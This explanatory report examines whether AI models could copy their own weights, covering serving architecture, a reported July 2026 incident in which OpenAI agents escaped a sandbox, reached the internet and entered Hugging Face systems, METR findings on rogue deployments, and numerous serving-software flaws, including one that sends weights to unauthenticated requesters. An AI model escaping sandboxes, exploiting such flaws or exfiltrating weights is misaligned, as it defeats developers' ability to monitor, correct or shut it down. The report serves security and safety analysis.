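# Vulnerabilities in AI serving software and the risk that a model copies its own weights

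## What is self-exfiltration, and what software lies between a model and its weights?

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own weights, without permission, to a machine its developer does not control. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. AI safety researchers worry mainly about self-exfiltration by misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. While such a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer can watch it, retrain it or switch it off. *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike's rule of thumb for whether you control a model: "is the model running on your servers". Leike argued that once a copy runs somewhere else, the administrators of that hardware may not answer or cooperate. Because copies and backups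 are easy to make, the developer probably cannot undo the loss.

Self-exfiltration involves ordinary computer security because a model can't do anything without other software. A serving stack loads the weights, receives requests and returns output, and other programs let the model use tools. All of this software has bugs, some of them serious. In July 2026, OpenAI's models used a flaw in a supporting service to get out of a test environment and onto the internet. Whether a flaw could also give a model access to its own weights depends on what each program holds and which machine it runs on.

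### What the weights are

RAND, a US research organisation that has studied how to protect model weights, uses the term "weights" for all the learnable parameters that training produces. They are stored on disk as ordinary but very large files. An inference engine is the program that loads the weights and uses them to turn input into output. The *Architecture Overview* for vLLM, an open-source inference engine, gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, which takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is about ten times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU, so the engine splits the weights into shards. With 16 such GPUs, each one loads roughly 50 gigabytes.

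Running a model does not give it access to its own weights. To produce the next piece of text, the engine turns the input into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible continuation. This arithmetic does not open files or output the weights. For a model to copy its weights, some other program has to read them from disk or GPU memory, and that program needs a connection to the right machine and permission to read them.

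The problem arises only where a developer keeps the weights private. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it has nothing to exfiltrate.

### One request, from the user to the sandbox and back

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is one or more models plus the components around them. When an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails, most of what the engineer thinks of as "the agent" is the components around the model.

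The engineer's request arrives at the agent scaffold, the software that passes a model's output to tools and returns the results. The scaffold assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the task, and perhaps some of the code in question, then sends it across the network to a gateway.

A gateway stands in front of many copies of the inference engine and picks one to handle each request. The frontier companies keep most of their serving stacks private, so the manuals of open-source projects are the closest public description. The gateway that SGLang, another open-source engine, provides for large deployments balances the load, checks which engines are healthy and can store conversation histories in a database. It can also do part of a scaffold's job by extracting tool calls from a model's output and connecting to outside tools itself. A gateway may therefore hold a lot of private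 data, but it doesn't need the weights. vLLM's developers built their own router from a modified copy of SGLang's gateway, so the two projects share some code and perhaps some bugs.

vLLM divides its work among several processes. An API server receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the units a language model works with. An engine core decides which requests to process next. GPU workers, one for each GPU, do the arithmetic and are the only processes that load the weights. An installation with four GPUs runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

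In this case, the model's output is a request to run the failing test. Programmers call this request a tool call, and it is only structured text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The customer's application extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and sends the result back as new input. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers do this instead. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no more tool calls. Because every action passes through the scaffold as text before it happens, the scaffold is a natural place to check proposed actions and block dangerous ones.

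To run the test, the scaffold sends the command to a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit what code run by a model can reach. OpenAI described the sandboxes its research agents had been using in its technical report on the July 2026 incident. Each run got its own container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. The container had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Some tasks were supposed to have no internet access, while others could fetch web pages through a central cache or packages from an internal mirror.

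Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides this software among an inference server, a scaffold server and a code execution server. Redwood, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, expects companies to put these servers on separate computers even if they aren't being very careful, because it is convenient to build the system that way. The table compares the parts of that design.

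| Component | Holds the weights | Runs code the model has just written | Reaches the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | No | No | Receives outside requests; may connect to outside tools |
| Inference engine | Yes, in the GPU workers | No | Rarely needs to |
| Agent scaffold | No | No, unless it shares a machine with the sandbox | Often |
| Sandbox | Normally no | Yes | Varies from no access to broad access |

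The phrase "the machine the AI is running on" is too vague to show most of these differences. When a Claude agent works on someone's laptop, the model runs in Anthropic's datacenter and its commands run on the laptop. Such an agent could try to break into the datacenter, but Redwood judges that it has "no advantages over any other external hacker".

Real systems sometimes combine parts that the table separates. People who run a personal agent often keep the scaffold and the executed commands on one computer. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, did the same with an agent that carried out machine-learning research, and the agent once used so much disk space that it crashed the machine. A more serious case is an AI company's own research, some of which probably requires weights on the same server where an agent executes code. Redwood advises sending agents' queries to a shared inference service where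 possible, because the company can monitor a service but has far less control over someone who has the weight files.

The entry for the inference engine's internet access also needs a qualification. Redwood sees no reason for inference servers to open outgoing connections, but vLLM needs them for an ordinary feature, fetching images and other media from web addresses that users supply. vLLM's *Security* advises operators to restrict which sites vLLM may contact. Otherwise, a user may be able to make the server send requests on the user's behalf, a class of flaw called server-side request forgery.

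### Flaws, scores and trust boundaries

A security flaw is a mistake in a program's design, code or settings that lets someone do what the owner didn't mean to allow. For example, a hotel lock has a security flaw if it opens for any guest's key card. A guest can enter the wrong room without breaking anything, because the lock is working as it was built.

When researchers disclose a flaw, it usually gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets everyone dealing with the flaw be sure they mean the same one. Many flaws also get a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 but doesn't show whether a particular system is exposed.

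OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, has a severity score of 7.5, which counts as High. The score's breakdown lists the loss of confidentiality as none and the loss of availability as high, so the whole 7.5 reflects the harm an attacker could do by disrupting the service. A reader who saw only "data exposure" and "High" next to the name of an inference engine might well misread them as meaning that weights had leaked.

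A trust boundary is the line where requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and ought to be checked. A pharmacy counter is one example, because a pharmacist checks the prescription before handing over any medicine. vLLM's developers warn that when a deployment spans several machines, the traffic between them is "insecure by default", and operators must put the machines on an isolated network. PyTorch, the software library that carries much of this traffic, sends it unencrypted and accepts connections without checking who is connecting. Its developers left out authorisation to make it faster.

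Leaving components inside the network unsecured is a defensible choice, but it means that the protection is at the network's edge. An operator who lets untrusted code inside that edge loses most of the protection. For an AI company, untrusted code includes the code its agents write, so that code belongs outside the edge.

### Four outcomes that news reports merge

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the July events a "rogue AI incident". A post on the forum LessWrong, *But have the weights left the server*, made the stronger claim that "OpenAI's AI went rogue and escaped." Both phrases leave unclear what got out and what it got out of. At least four different things could have happened, and each would need different evidence to confirm.

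Code leaves a sandbox when a command that a model wrote reaches files, machines or networks that the sandbox should have blocked. This happened in July. OpenAI's summary lists unauthorised communication between agents, the exploitation of flaws in shared infrastructure, internet access and entry into other organisations' systems, but no copying of the weights.

A criminal, a spy or, in principle, a model could gain control of a serving machine (a computer in the serving stack). Control of a gateway may expose conversations. A machine with GPU workers holds model weights, though perhaps only some of them, since a large model can be split across several machines.

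A rogue deployment can run inside the company. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines the term as any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. That includes a deployment by an employee who skips the monitoring out of laziness, or by a thief who runs a stolen copy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This excludes the thief's copy, because the thief knows about it and wants it running. METR's definition is more useful for asking what a model might do by itself.

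METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents use a company's computers without permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These findings do not show that models can copy their weights outside the company. A rogue deployment does not require that, because unauthorised agents can keep sending requests to the company's own inference engine.

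Finally, the weights can leave the company. A complete, usable copy, which may be hundreds of gigabytes, has to cross the company's network boundary and reach a machine that somebody else controls. Only this outcome counts as self-exfiltration, when the model itself causes it.

The four outcomes don't have to happen in order. An employee with the right permissions could steal the weights without any sandbox failing. An agent that already works on a machine with weights could start a rogue deployment without escaping from anything. So we can infer very little about the other outcomes from a report of one.

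The LessWrong post drew an argument on just this point. Its demand was that after every sandbox escape the company should have to demonstrate that no copy of the model is running elsewhere. One commenter replied that models very rarely have access to their own weights, and put the objection as a near-equality:

$$P(\text{weights left} \mid \text{Hugging Face attack}) \approx P(\text{weights left})$$

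The left side is the probability that the weights got out, given that the agents attacked Hugging Face, whose systems they entered. The right side is the same probability for someone who has never heard of the attack. If the two are about equal, the attack is no evidence of exfiltration. The commenter acknowledged that the claim depends on the machines with the weights being properly separate from the ones the agents were using. Others in the thread were less sure. One pointed out that a model had gained full control of the machine its code ran on and had moved on to other systems. Another agreed that the separation was likely but called it "only a guess".

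The commenter's reasoning is sound, though the guess is its weak part. A sandbox escape raises the odds of exfiltration if the sandbox shares a network or passwords with the machines that hold the weights, but outsiders can't work out by how much. If the two are truly separate, an escape doesn't change the odds. Records of what left the machines that hold the weights would be more direct evidence than a fuller account of the sandbox escape.

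### The outsider, the employee and the model

A person can also take the weights. The damage may be much the same, since Leike's point about copies and backups applies no matter who makes them. But a person and a model start from different positions, and they still lack different things once the weights are out.

An outside hacker has to find a way into the company's network, while an employee already has a badge, an account and perhaps a legitimate reason to handle the files. A model's position depends on the job it has been given. A model working on a customer's laptop is an outsider, but one working as a research agent in the company's datacenter, with credentials and a place to run code, looks much more like an employee. Either kind of human thief presumably has somewhere to put the files and people to run them, whereas a model would have to find the storage and hardware itself. Insiders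 and outsiders may also cooperate, and Redwood thinks it very likely that spies inside a company would work with attackers outside it.

According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists protections against self-exfiltration among its measures against insider threats. These measures include both background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights and sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

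## What security flaws have been found in model-serving software?

Since late 2024, security researchers have published dozens of flaws in the open-source programs that serve AI models. The worst allow remote code execution, which lets someone run commands on a machine over a network. This directly threatens the model's weights if the machine holds them. Most of the flaws come from a few well-known programming mistakes, some of which reappeared after developers had fixed them. There are far fewer public reports of attackers using the flaws.

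### Unsafe deserialization and ShadowMQ

When one program sends data to another, it turns the data into a string of bytes, and the receiving program has to rebuild it, a step called deserialization. Many Python programs use a format called pickle for this, which is convenient but safe only when the data comes from a trusted source. CERT/CC, a US-sponsored centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, explains that a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data as well as the data itself. Python carries out those instructions while it loads the file, so whoever writes the file can decide what the receiving computer does.

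In 2024 the security company Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running Meta's models, accepted pickled data over the network without checking who had sent it. The data arrived through ZeroMQ, a widely used library for passing messages between processes and machines. Oligo then found nearly the same mistake in five other serving products and named the pattern ShadowMQ. The table shows the situation in November 2025, when Oligo published its account.

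| Product | CVE | CVSS score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 or 9.3, depending on the scorer | Fixed in October 2024 by replacing pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | Old V0 engine left unfixed; newer V1 engine unaffected |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 or 9.3, depending on the scorer | Fixed in version 0.18.2, which checks that messages are authentic |
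| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | None yet | Fixed in June 2025 with msgpack, a safer format |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Unpatched |
| SGLang | None | None | Incomplete fixes |

Accounts of the vLLM flaw differ. Oligo lists it as fixed because vLLM's developers had made the V1 engine the default in place of V0. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the maintainers decided not to fix it because V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and a fix would have required invasive changes. The most accurate account is from The Hacker News, a security news site, which called the flaw "not fixed" but addressed by the change of default. Anyone who deliberately kept V0 running remained exposed, and the maintainers advised them to use a secure network.

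The flaw also matters only when V0 splits a model across several machines. The maintainers did not expect this to be common, and it probably isn't among vLLM's users as a whole. That is less reassuring for the largest models, which don't fit on one machine.

There is little sign that attackers took an interest in the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165*, its official record, includes a May 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30165* gives an EPSS score of about 0.4 percent, which is the estimated chance that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. Oligo did find thousands of ZeroMQ connection points open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But many kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, so the figure isn't a count of vulnerable AI systems.

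After SGLang's incomplete fixes, CERT/CC reported in March 2026 that two of the software's optional features also used pickle to deserialize data unsafely. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives one of these flaws a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as vulnerable. Version 0.5.10 fixed both flaws. Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described three more. Two again involved unsafe deserialization, and the third let an attacker write files outside the intended directory.

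CERT/CC found the mistake again in July, in a backup feature for models that SGLang divides among many GPUs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) scores that flaw at 9.1. Neither the May notice nor the July notice included a patch, and the maintainers did not reply to CERT/CC.

CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that the maintainers had nonetheless begun moving the code from pickle to msgpack, although pickle was still the default. At the end of July, CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches. One was in SGLang's filter for dangerous pickled data, which relied on an incomplete list of forbidden contents.

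A related critical flaw followed in October, in which SGLang could run text from outside as Python code. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) lists versions 0.5.10 through 0.5.22 as vulnerable. An operator who had updated to 0.5.10 in response to the March notice would have installed the earliest version with the October flaw.

SGLang's choice of format is not unusual. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) reports a critical deserialization flaw in LightLLM, another inference engine. Most of the flaws in the SGLang notices can be exploited only if an operator has enabled a particular feature and the attacker can reach the service over the network, which the scores alone don't show.

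### Untrusted model code in vLLM

vLLM's handling of untrusted model code shows that a fix can leave much of a problem in place. A model's page on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, can include Python code as well as weights. Some models need this code to run, but it could be malicious, so vLLM has a setting that lets an operator refuse to run it.

NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (January 2026) reports that vLLM sometimes loaded such code without checking the setting. The flaw appeared in version 0.10.1, and version 0.14.0 fixed it. The code ran while the server was starting up, before it handled any requests, so an attacker didn't need access to the running server and only had to influence which model the operator loaded or what was in it.

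In March 2026 it became clear that the repair had missed two of vLLM's own source files, which trusted remote code whatever setting the operator chose. This flaw, CVE-2026-27893, also dates from version 0.10.1 according to NVD, and it lasted until version 0.18.0. An operator who installed the repaired version, 0.14.0, in January and refused remote code would still have run a malicious model's code if the model was one of the two affected types.

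Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* and CVE-2026-27893 are probably two identifiers for one flaw, because both descriptions are of the same permanently switched setting. Red Hat, which sells its own packaged versions of vLLM, scores the flaw at 8.8 and names the two types of model as NemotronVL and KimiK25. If the identifiers do refer to one flaw, the record shows one incomplete fix and no evidence of a second.

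In June 2026 NVD published another flaw that could let a malicious model run code on a vLLM server. The developers had written a safety check as an assertion, a statement meant for catching bugs during testing. Python skips assertions in its "optimised" mode, so the check never ran in that mode. Version 0.22.0 fixed the flaw. CERT/CC reported a similar problem in SGLang, where a specially made model file could run code on the server through a feature for ranking documents (CVE-2026-5760).

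An attacker can exploit any of these flaws only if somebody loads a malicious model. The danger is real for a company that tries out dozens of downloaded models a week, but much smaller for a developer that serves only weights it trained itself. Red Hat advises those who can't update to load only trusted models and restrict the server's access to outside repositories.

### Images and memory errors

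Many models now accept images, which the inference engine has to decode before the model can use them. Decoders are complicated programs that routinely open files from untrusted sources, and engines generally use third-party ones. A mistake in a decoder can let a malformed file overwrite parts of the computer's memory.

CVE-2026-22778 is a flaw in how vLLM handles invalid images. It has a severity score of 9.8 because it can contribute to remote code execution by an attacker who only needs to send the server a request. According to NVD, the flaw affects versions starting with 0.8.3 and was fixed in 0.14.1. It is in some ways more worrying than the vLLM flaw in ShadowMQ, because accepting images is much more common for a server than splitting the old V0 engine across machines was.

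We also can't tell from the version number 0.14.1 when every user got the fix. NVD published the flaw on 2 February 2026. The entry's change history shows that Red Hat added references to new updates for its own products on 29 June, almost five months later. Some of Red Hat's builds had received the fix well before then, but a customer who followed only vLLM's version numbers could easily have misjudged whether their own build had it.

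Memory errors have affected other engines too. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). The flaws were in the component that runs models written in Python, and some of Triton's other components also use it. Wiz warned that an attacker without a password could potentially take over the server and steal the models on it. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA acknowledged them the next day. NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August, 81 days after the report.

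NKI's *CVE-2025-23319*, from Hungary's national cybersecurity institute, gives the best known of the Triton flaws a severity score of 8.1, which counts as High. A notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council gives other Triton flaws disclosed in August 2025 scores of 9.8 and 9.1, both Critical. CVE-2025-23319 scores lower because it is harder to exploit, not because a takeover would do less damage. NKI rates the possible loss of secrecy, integrity and availability all as high. The flaws in NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) range from ones that only let an attacker crash the server to ones that might let an attacker run code.

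The most recent case is in llama.cpp, an engine that people often use to run models on their own laptops and workstations. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reported a memory error (CVE-2026-137567, severity score 9.8) in an optional component that spreads a model's work over several machines. The error affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released a fixed build, b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Someone who runs llama.cpp on one laptop without that component is not affected.

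### Request forgery in LMDeploy

LMDeploy, an inference engine from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can fetch an image from a web address that a user supplies. Before version 0.12.3, it didn't check whether the address belonged to a private network, so a user could make the server send requests to machines the user couldn't reach directly, an attack called server-side request forgery. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* gives the flaw a score of 7.5.

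News of this flaw spread because someone tried to exploit it so quickly. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, recorded an attempt at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026, which its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) puts at 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared. GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public database, gives the publication time as 15:04 on 21 April, which matches that interval.

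The 12.5 hours is the time to the first attempt that Sysdig saw. It leaves out a notice that LMDeploy's developers had posted in the project's repository on 18 April, because people can find such notices only by watching individual projects. Somebody who was watching LMDeploy would have had about three and a half days. The target was a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, so no real user of LMDeploy lost anything. Sysdig set it up only after the advisory came out, so it could not have detected earlier attempts.

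LMDeploy is much less popular than vLLM, and Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time of the attempt. The attacker did much more than check that the flaw worked, spending eight minutes using it to look for other services behind the server. Sysdig thinks the advisory was detailed enough to build an attack from, and that language models now speed up this work. The second claim is plausible, but Sysdig offers no evidence that this attacker used a language model. An operator who installs patches once a month would have patched too late.

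Sysdig argues that request forgery is unusually serious on the GPU machines that serve models. These machines often have broad permissions in their owner's cloud account, which may include access to stored model files.

LMDeploy's repair was also incomplete. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* describes a flaw, with a score of 7.7, in versions up to 0.14.0. LMDeploy by then checked for private addresses, but a request could still reach one through a redirect. The developers have since fixed the flaw. A similar request-forgery flaw in SGLang was among the six flaws that CERT/CC published in July.

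### Missing authentication and a flaw that exposes weights

Most of the flaws so far threaten weights only indirectly, by giving an attacker some control over a machine that may hold them. CVE-2026-15978, one of SGLang's six July flaws, exposes the weights directly, and CERT/CC describes it in its notice as "model weight exfiltration". If the operator hasn't set any API keys (the passwords that programs use to identify themselves), anyone who can reach the server over the network can make it send out all of the model's weights.

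INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and lists SGLang versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. Serving engines can legitimately send weights from one machine to another, but SGLang did not check who was requesting them. The flaw's CVSS score is 7.5, well below the 9.8 of several flaws that allow remote code execution. A CVSS base score does not account for the value of the exposed information, so it is the same whether the model is free to download or was very expensive to train.

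Many people who run SGLang would lose very little if someone copied their weights. CERT/CC's examples of models that SGLang serves include Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers have released weights to the public. The flaw matters to operators with private weights, including companies that have adapted an open model using their own data. An attacker can exploit it only if the operator leaves the server reachable and doesn't set a key, and serious AI companies presumably do neither on purpose. But it is the clearest public example of a flaw in a serving program that would let an attacker get the weights without first taking control of the machine.

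Similar omissions affect the software around the engine. LMCache is an add-on for vLLM that stores intermediate results so the engine doesn't have to recompute them. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), anyone who can reach an LMCache server over the network can run code on it without a password (CVE-2026-105192). No fix existed when the article was published in October.

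That same month, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported two flaws in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Companies use this gateway to connect their applications to models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models' weights are on the providers' machines, so taking over a customer's gateway would not give an attacker access to them.

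### Why do the same mistakes come back?

One reason is that developers copy code. Oligo found that the vulnerable file in SGLang began with "Adapted from vLLM", and that Modular had borrowed from both projects. Copying is normal and usually sensible in open-source software, but fixing the original doesn't fix the copies, so someone has to keep track of where the code went.

Copying can't be the whole explanation, because SGLang's developers also used pickle in features they added themselves. Avi Lumelsky, the Oligo researcher who wrote up ShadowMQ, blames a culture in which "performance is king" and projects move very fast. Lumelsky adds that manuals rarely warn about the risky functions, and that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. Lumelsky doesn't show that such a tool wrote any of the vulnerable code.

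Developers also assume that the network is trustworthy. vLLM's developers, for example, leave it to operators to isolate the traffic between machines. This is risky when software accepts connections from anywhere by default. The vLLM flaw that OSV lists as "data exposure" arose because the main machine opened an internal connection point to every network it was attached to. SGLang did much the same by default in one of the flaws that CERT/CC reported in May.

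Missing authentication makes this worse. According to Sysdig, some administrative functions in the vulnerable versions of LMDeploy required no password by default. This is convenient for a researcher who wants to get a model running quickly, but the experiment may later become the company's product, with the same settings. Some security improvements also take a long time to help because they are off by default. By July 2026, SGLang's developers had offered a way to turn off pickle for internal messages, but it protected only the operators who knew about it and changed the setting.

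More people are looking for flaws in serving software, so the large number of disclosures doesn't show that the software is getting worse. The four sets of SGLang flaws that CERT/CC published in March, May and July 2026 each came from a different reporter. Researchers are also automating the search. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) concerns fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. Scrutiny explains less about the incomplete fixes. It explains why someone noticed them, but the developers of vLLM, SGLang and LMDeploy had each been warned about the kind of mistake involved and still left some of it in their code.

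It is less clear what these flaws mean for the companies with the most valuable weights, which may run private engines, or hardened versions of the open ones behind several layers of protection. Oligo reproduces the SGLang project's own list of adopters, which includes xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The list doesn't show which versions these companies run, which features they use or whether the servers hold anything secret. A cloud provider could be listed because its customers like SGLang.

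Attackers can't read a private engine's code at leisure, but neither can the outside researchers who found most of the flaws described here. The engineers who write it face the same pressure for speed and must also move data between many machines. They have very likely made some of the same mistakes, though a company with a good security team has probably caught the crudest ones. The public advisories are better evidence of the kinds of flaw to expect in such a system than of how many it has. Nearly all of them describe an attacker who connects from outside, so they don't show whether the model being served could use the same flaws.

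## Could the model being served use such a flaw, or only an outsider?

Most published flaws in serving software would not directly help the model that the software runs. To use one, an attacker usually has to send requests to the server, publish a malicious model or already be on the internal network. A model that only produces text can't do any of these things. But other programs process that text, and a flaw in one of them could in principle give the model some control over that program. Advisories, the public notices that describe flaws, rarely show whether a model could exploit a flaw through its output.

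### What an advisory shows about the attacker

A CVSS score comes with a short code that records what the attacker needs. In version 4 of the scoring system, according to the security company Rapid7 (2023), the code records the attacker's position, which may be anywhere on a connected network, on a neighbouring network, on the machine itself or physically in front of it. It also records what access rights the attacker must already have, whether somebody else has to act, and whether the attack depends on particular conditions.

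OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) covers CVE-2026-27893, the flaw that let certain models' code run on vLLM servers after the operator had refused it. The attacker is a malicious publisher, and the operator has to load the publisher's model, so the severity code lists user action as a requirement. Without that entry, the rest of the code could suggest a stranger breaking into a running server, because it describes an attack that works over a network, isn't complicated and requires no access rights.

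In other advisories, the attacker is an outside client, meaning anyone who can send requests to the server. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a vLLM flaw that such a client could use to disrupt the service for everyone connected. Red Hat advises operators to accept connections only from trusted clients or internal networks.

That advice doesn't help against an attacker who is already on the internal network. OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* describes a flaw in how vLLM machines communicate. The flaw affects only one way of passing stored results between machines, and only in the old V0 engine.

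Flaws are usually rated "critical" based on what an outsider could do with them. vLLM's *Security Policy*, for example, defines the rating by what a remote attacker can do without any access rights or help from a user. The rating is therefore useful for judging a server's exposure to outsiders, but it gives very little information about the server's exposure to the model it runs.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) studied 295 advisories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advisories had fields for the affected package, the severity and the type of coding mistake, but none for whether a model's output could trigger the flaw, so the researchers classified a random sample of 100 by hand.

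Of the advisories in the sample, 20 percent fell under "excessive agency", which means that a system gives its model too much freedom or too many permissions. Another 18 percent fell under prompt injection, in which someone changes a model's behaviour through text that it reads. We can't add these figures, because 37 percent of the advisories fell into more than one category. The sample also included agent frameworks, where a model's output matters more, so the shares for inference engines alone are probably lower.

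Shifat and colleagues found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models. Most of the flaws were familiar ones, such as unsafe deserialization. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the type of flaw whether a model's output can trigger it, so someone has to find out what data reaches the faulty code.

### What a served model can reach

An outside client decides when to connect, which of the server's functions to call and what to attach. A served model has no network connection of its own, and other software decides what input it gets.

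A gateway or scaffold searches the model's text for tool calls, and other programs may store, display or grade it. If one of these programs handles unexpected text badly, the model can reach the flaw through its output, without a direct connection to the program.

Tools can greatly change what a model can reach. If the model writes code that runs in a sandbox, that code may be able to open network connections. The model can then act much like an outside client or like someone on the internal network, depending on where the sandbox is.

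vLLM's security guide warns about an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python in a container. The container has no network isolation by default, so the code may be able to reach the operator's internal services. The guide suggests that operators of real products build something stricter.

Blocking direct internet access may not be enough either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the workloads in the July 2026 incident had no direct access but could reach shared services, which provided a way out.

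Two companies can therefore run the same model on the same engine version and face different risks. If one offers a plain chatbot and the other a coding agent, a flaw in an internal service might matter only to the second.

### Is a model's output trusted?

Operators usually draw the main trust boundary between the user and the server. The server checks requests as they arrive, and the programs behind it trust one another. Operators who draw the boundary there assume that the model's output doesn't need checking, because it comes from the trusted side.

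Developers can misplace this trust boundary even when no model is involved. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists a flaw in which part of vLLM treated data from a caller as if a trusted internal component had prepared it.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, treats the model as untrusted. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* tells developers to "treat the model as any other user". For example, a program should check the model's output before passing any of it to a database or a command line. OWASP reasons that people can steer the output with their prompts, so a careless program gives them indirect access to its functions. vLLM's guide gives much the same reason for its warning about the Python tool.

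In both cases the attacker is a person, and the model only relays the attack. The checks should still help against a misaligned model, since a program that rejects malformed text will reject it whatever its origin. But a misaligned model would have many more opportunities, because its output passes through the same programs all day, whereas a person using prompt injection has to get text to the model each time. The operator also can't stop a misaligned model by blocking a suspicious customer.

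Security researchers have mostly left this case out. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of AI models that companies offer as online services. They define five trust boundaries and six classes of attacker:

- users who send requests
- customers who upload data to fine-tune the model
- people who control web pages or documents that the model reads
- observers who learn from the timing of other customers' requests or from encrypted traffic
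- the provider itself, or an intermediary
- suppliers of malicious data, models or software

The served model isn't on the list. The review does call the model "a potential weapon against its own operator", but the phrase seems to refer to users who trick a model into breaking its operator's rules.

Narrower studies make similar choices. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) proposes a defence that works alongside the serving engine. It assumes that the attacker is a user of the service and excludes attacks on the serving system itself. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines software for running models on personal computers. It considers dangerous models, but treats them as malformed files that could harm the program loading them, so the attacker is again the malicious publisher.

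These assumptions are sensible for most operators. A shop that uses a small downloaded model to answer customers' questions faces far more risk from strangers on the internet than from the model. But because of these assumptions, few researchers have looked for attacks by served models, so the lack of published examples is weak evidence that such attacks are impossible.

Based on laboratory work at Harvard, Radway and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* that the inference engine needs to be defended against the model it runs.

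OpenAI has come to a related view. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, August 2026) announced more isolated sandboxes for untrusted code, including "software that could be compromised while processing model outputs". This wording covers ordinary programs that read a model's output as well as code that a model has written. OpenAI didn't name the programs, so the phrase could refer to graders, file converters, inference engines or all of them. OpenAI was describing a precaution, not reporting that a model had taken over a program in this way.

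Some engine developers already recommend a similar precaution for other reasons. Debian's *SECURITY.md*, a copy of llama.cpp's security policy, calls it "crucial to sandbox the model execution" to protect private data from leaks and unauthorised access. Following this advice would also limit what a misaligned model could do after taking over the engine.

### From a critical flaw to a takeover

Someone who reads that an inference engine has a critical flaw may conclude that the model running on it could take it over. That conclusion needs several more premises:

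1. The operator runs an affected version with the affected feature switched on. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), from the organisation that maintains the scoring system, stresses that a base score measures severity and not risk.
2. The faulty code processes something that the model can influence. Most advisories for serving software give no reason to think so, because they describe a client's request, a model file or traffic between machines.
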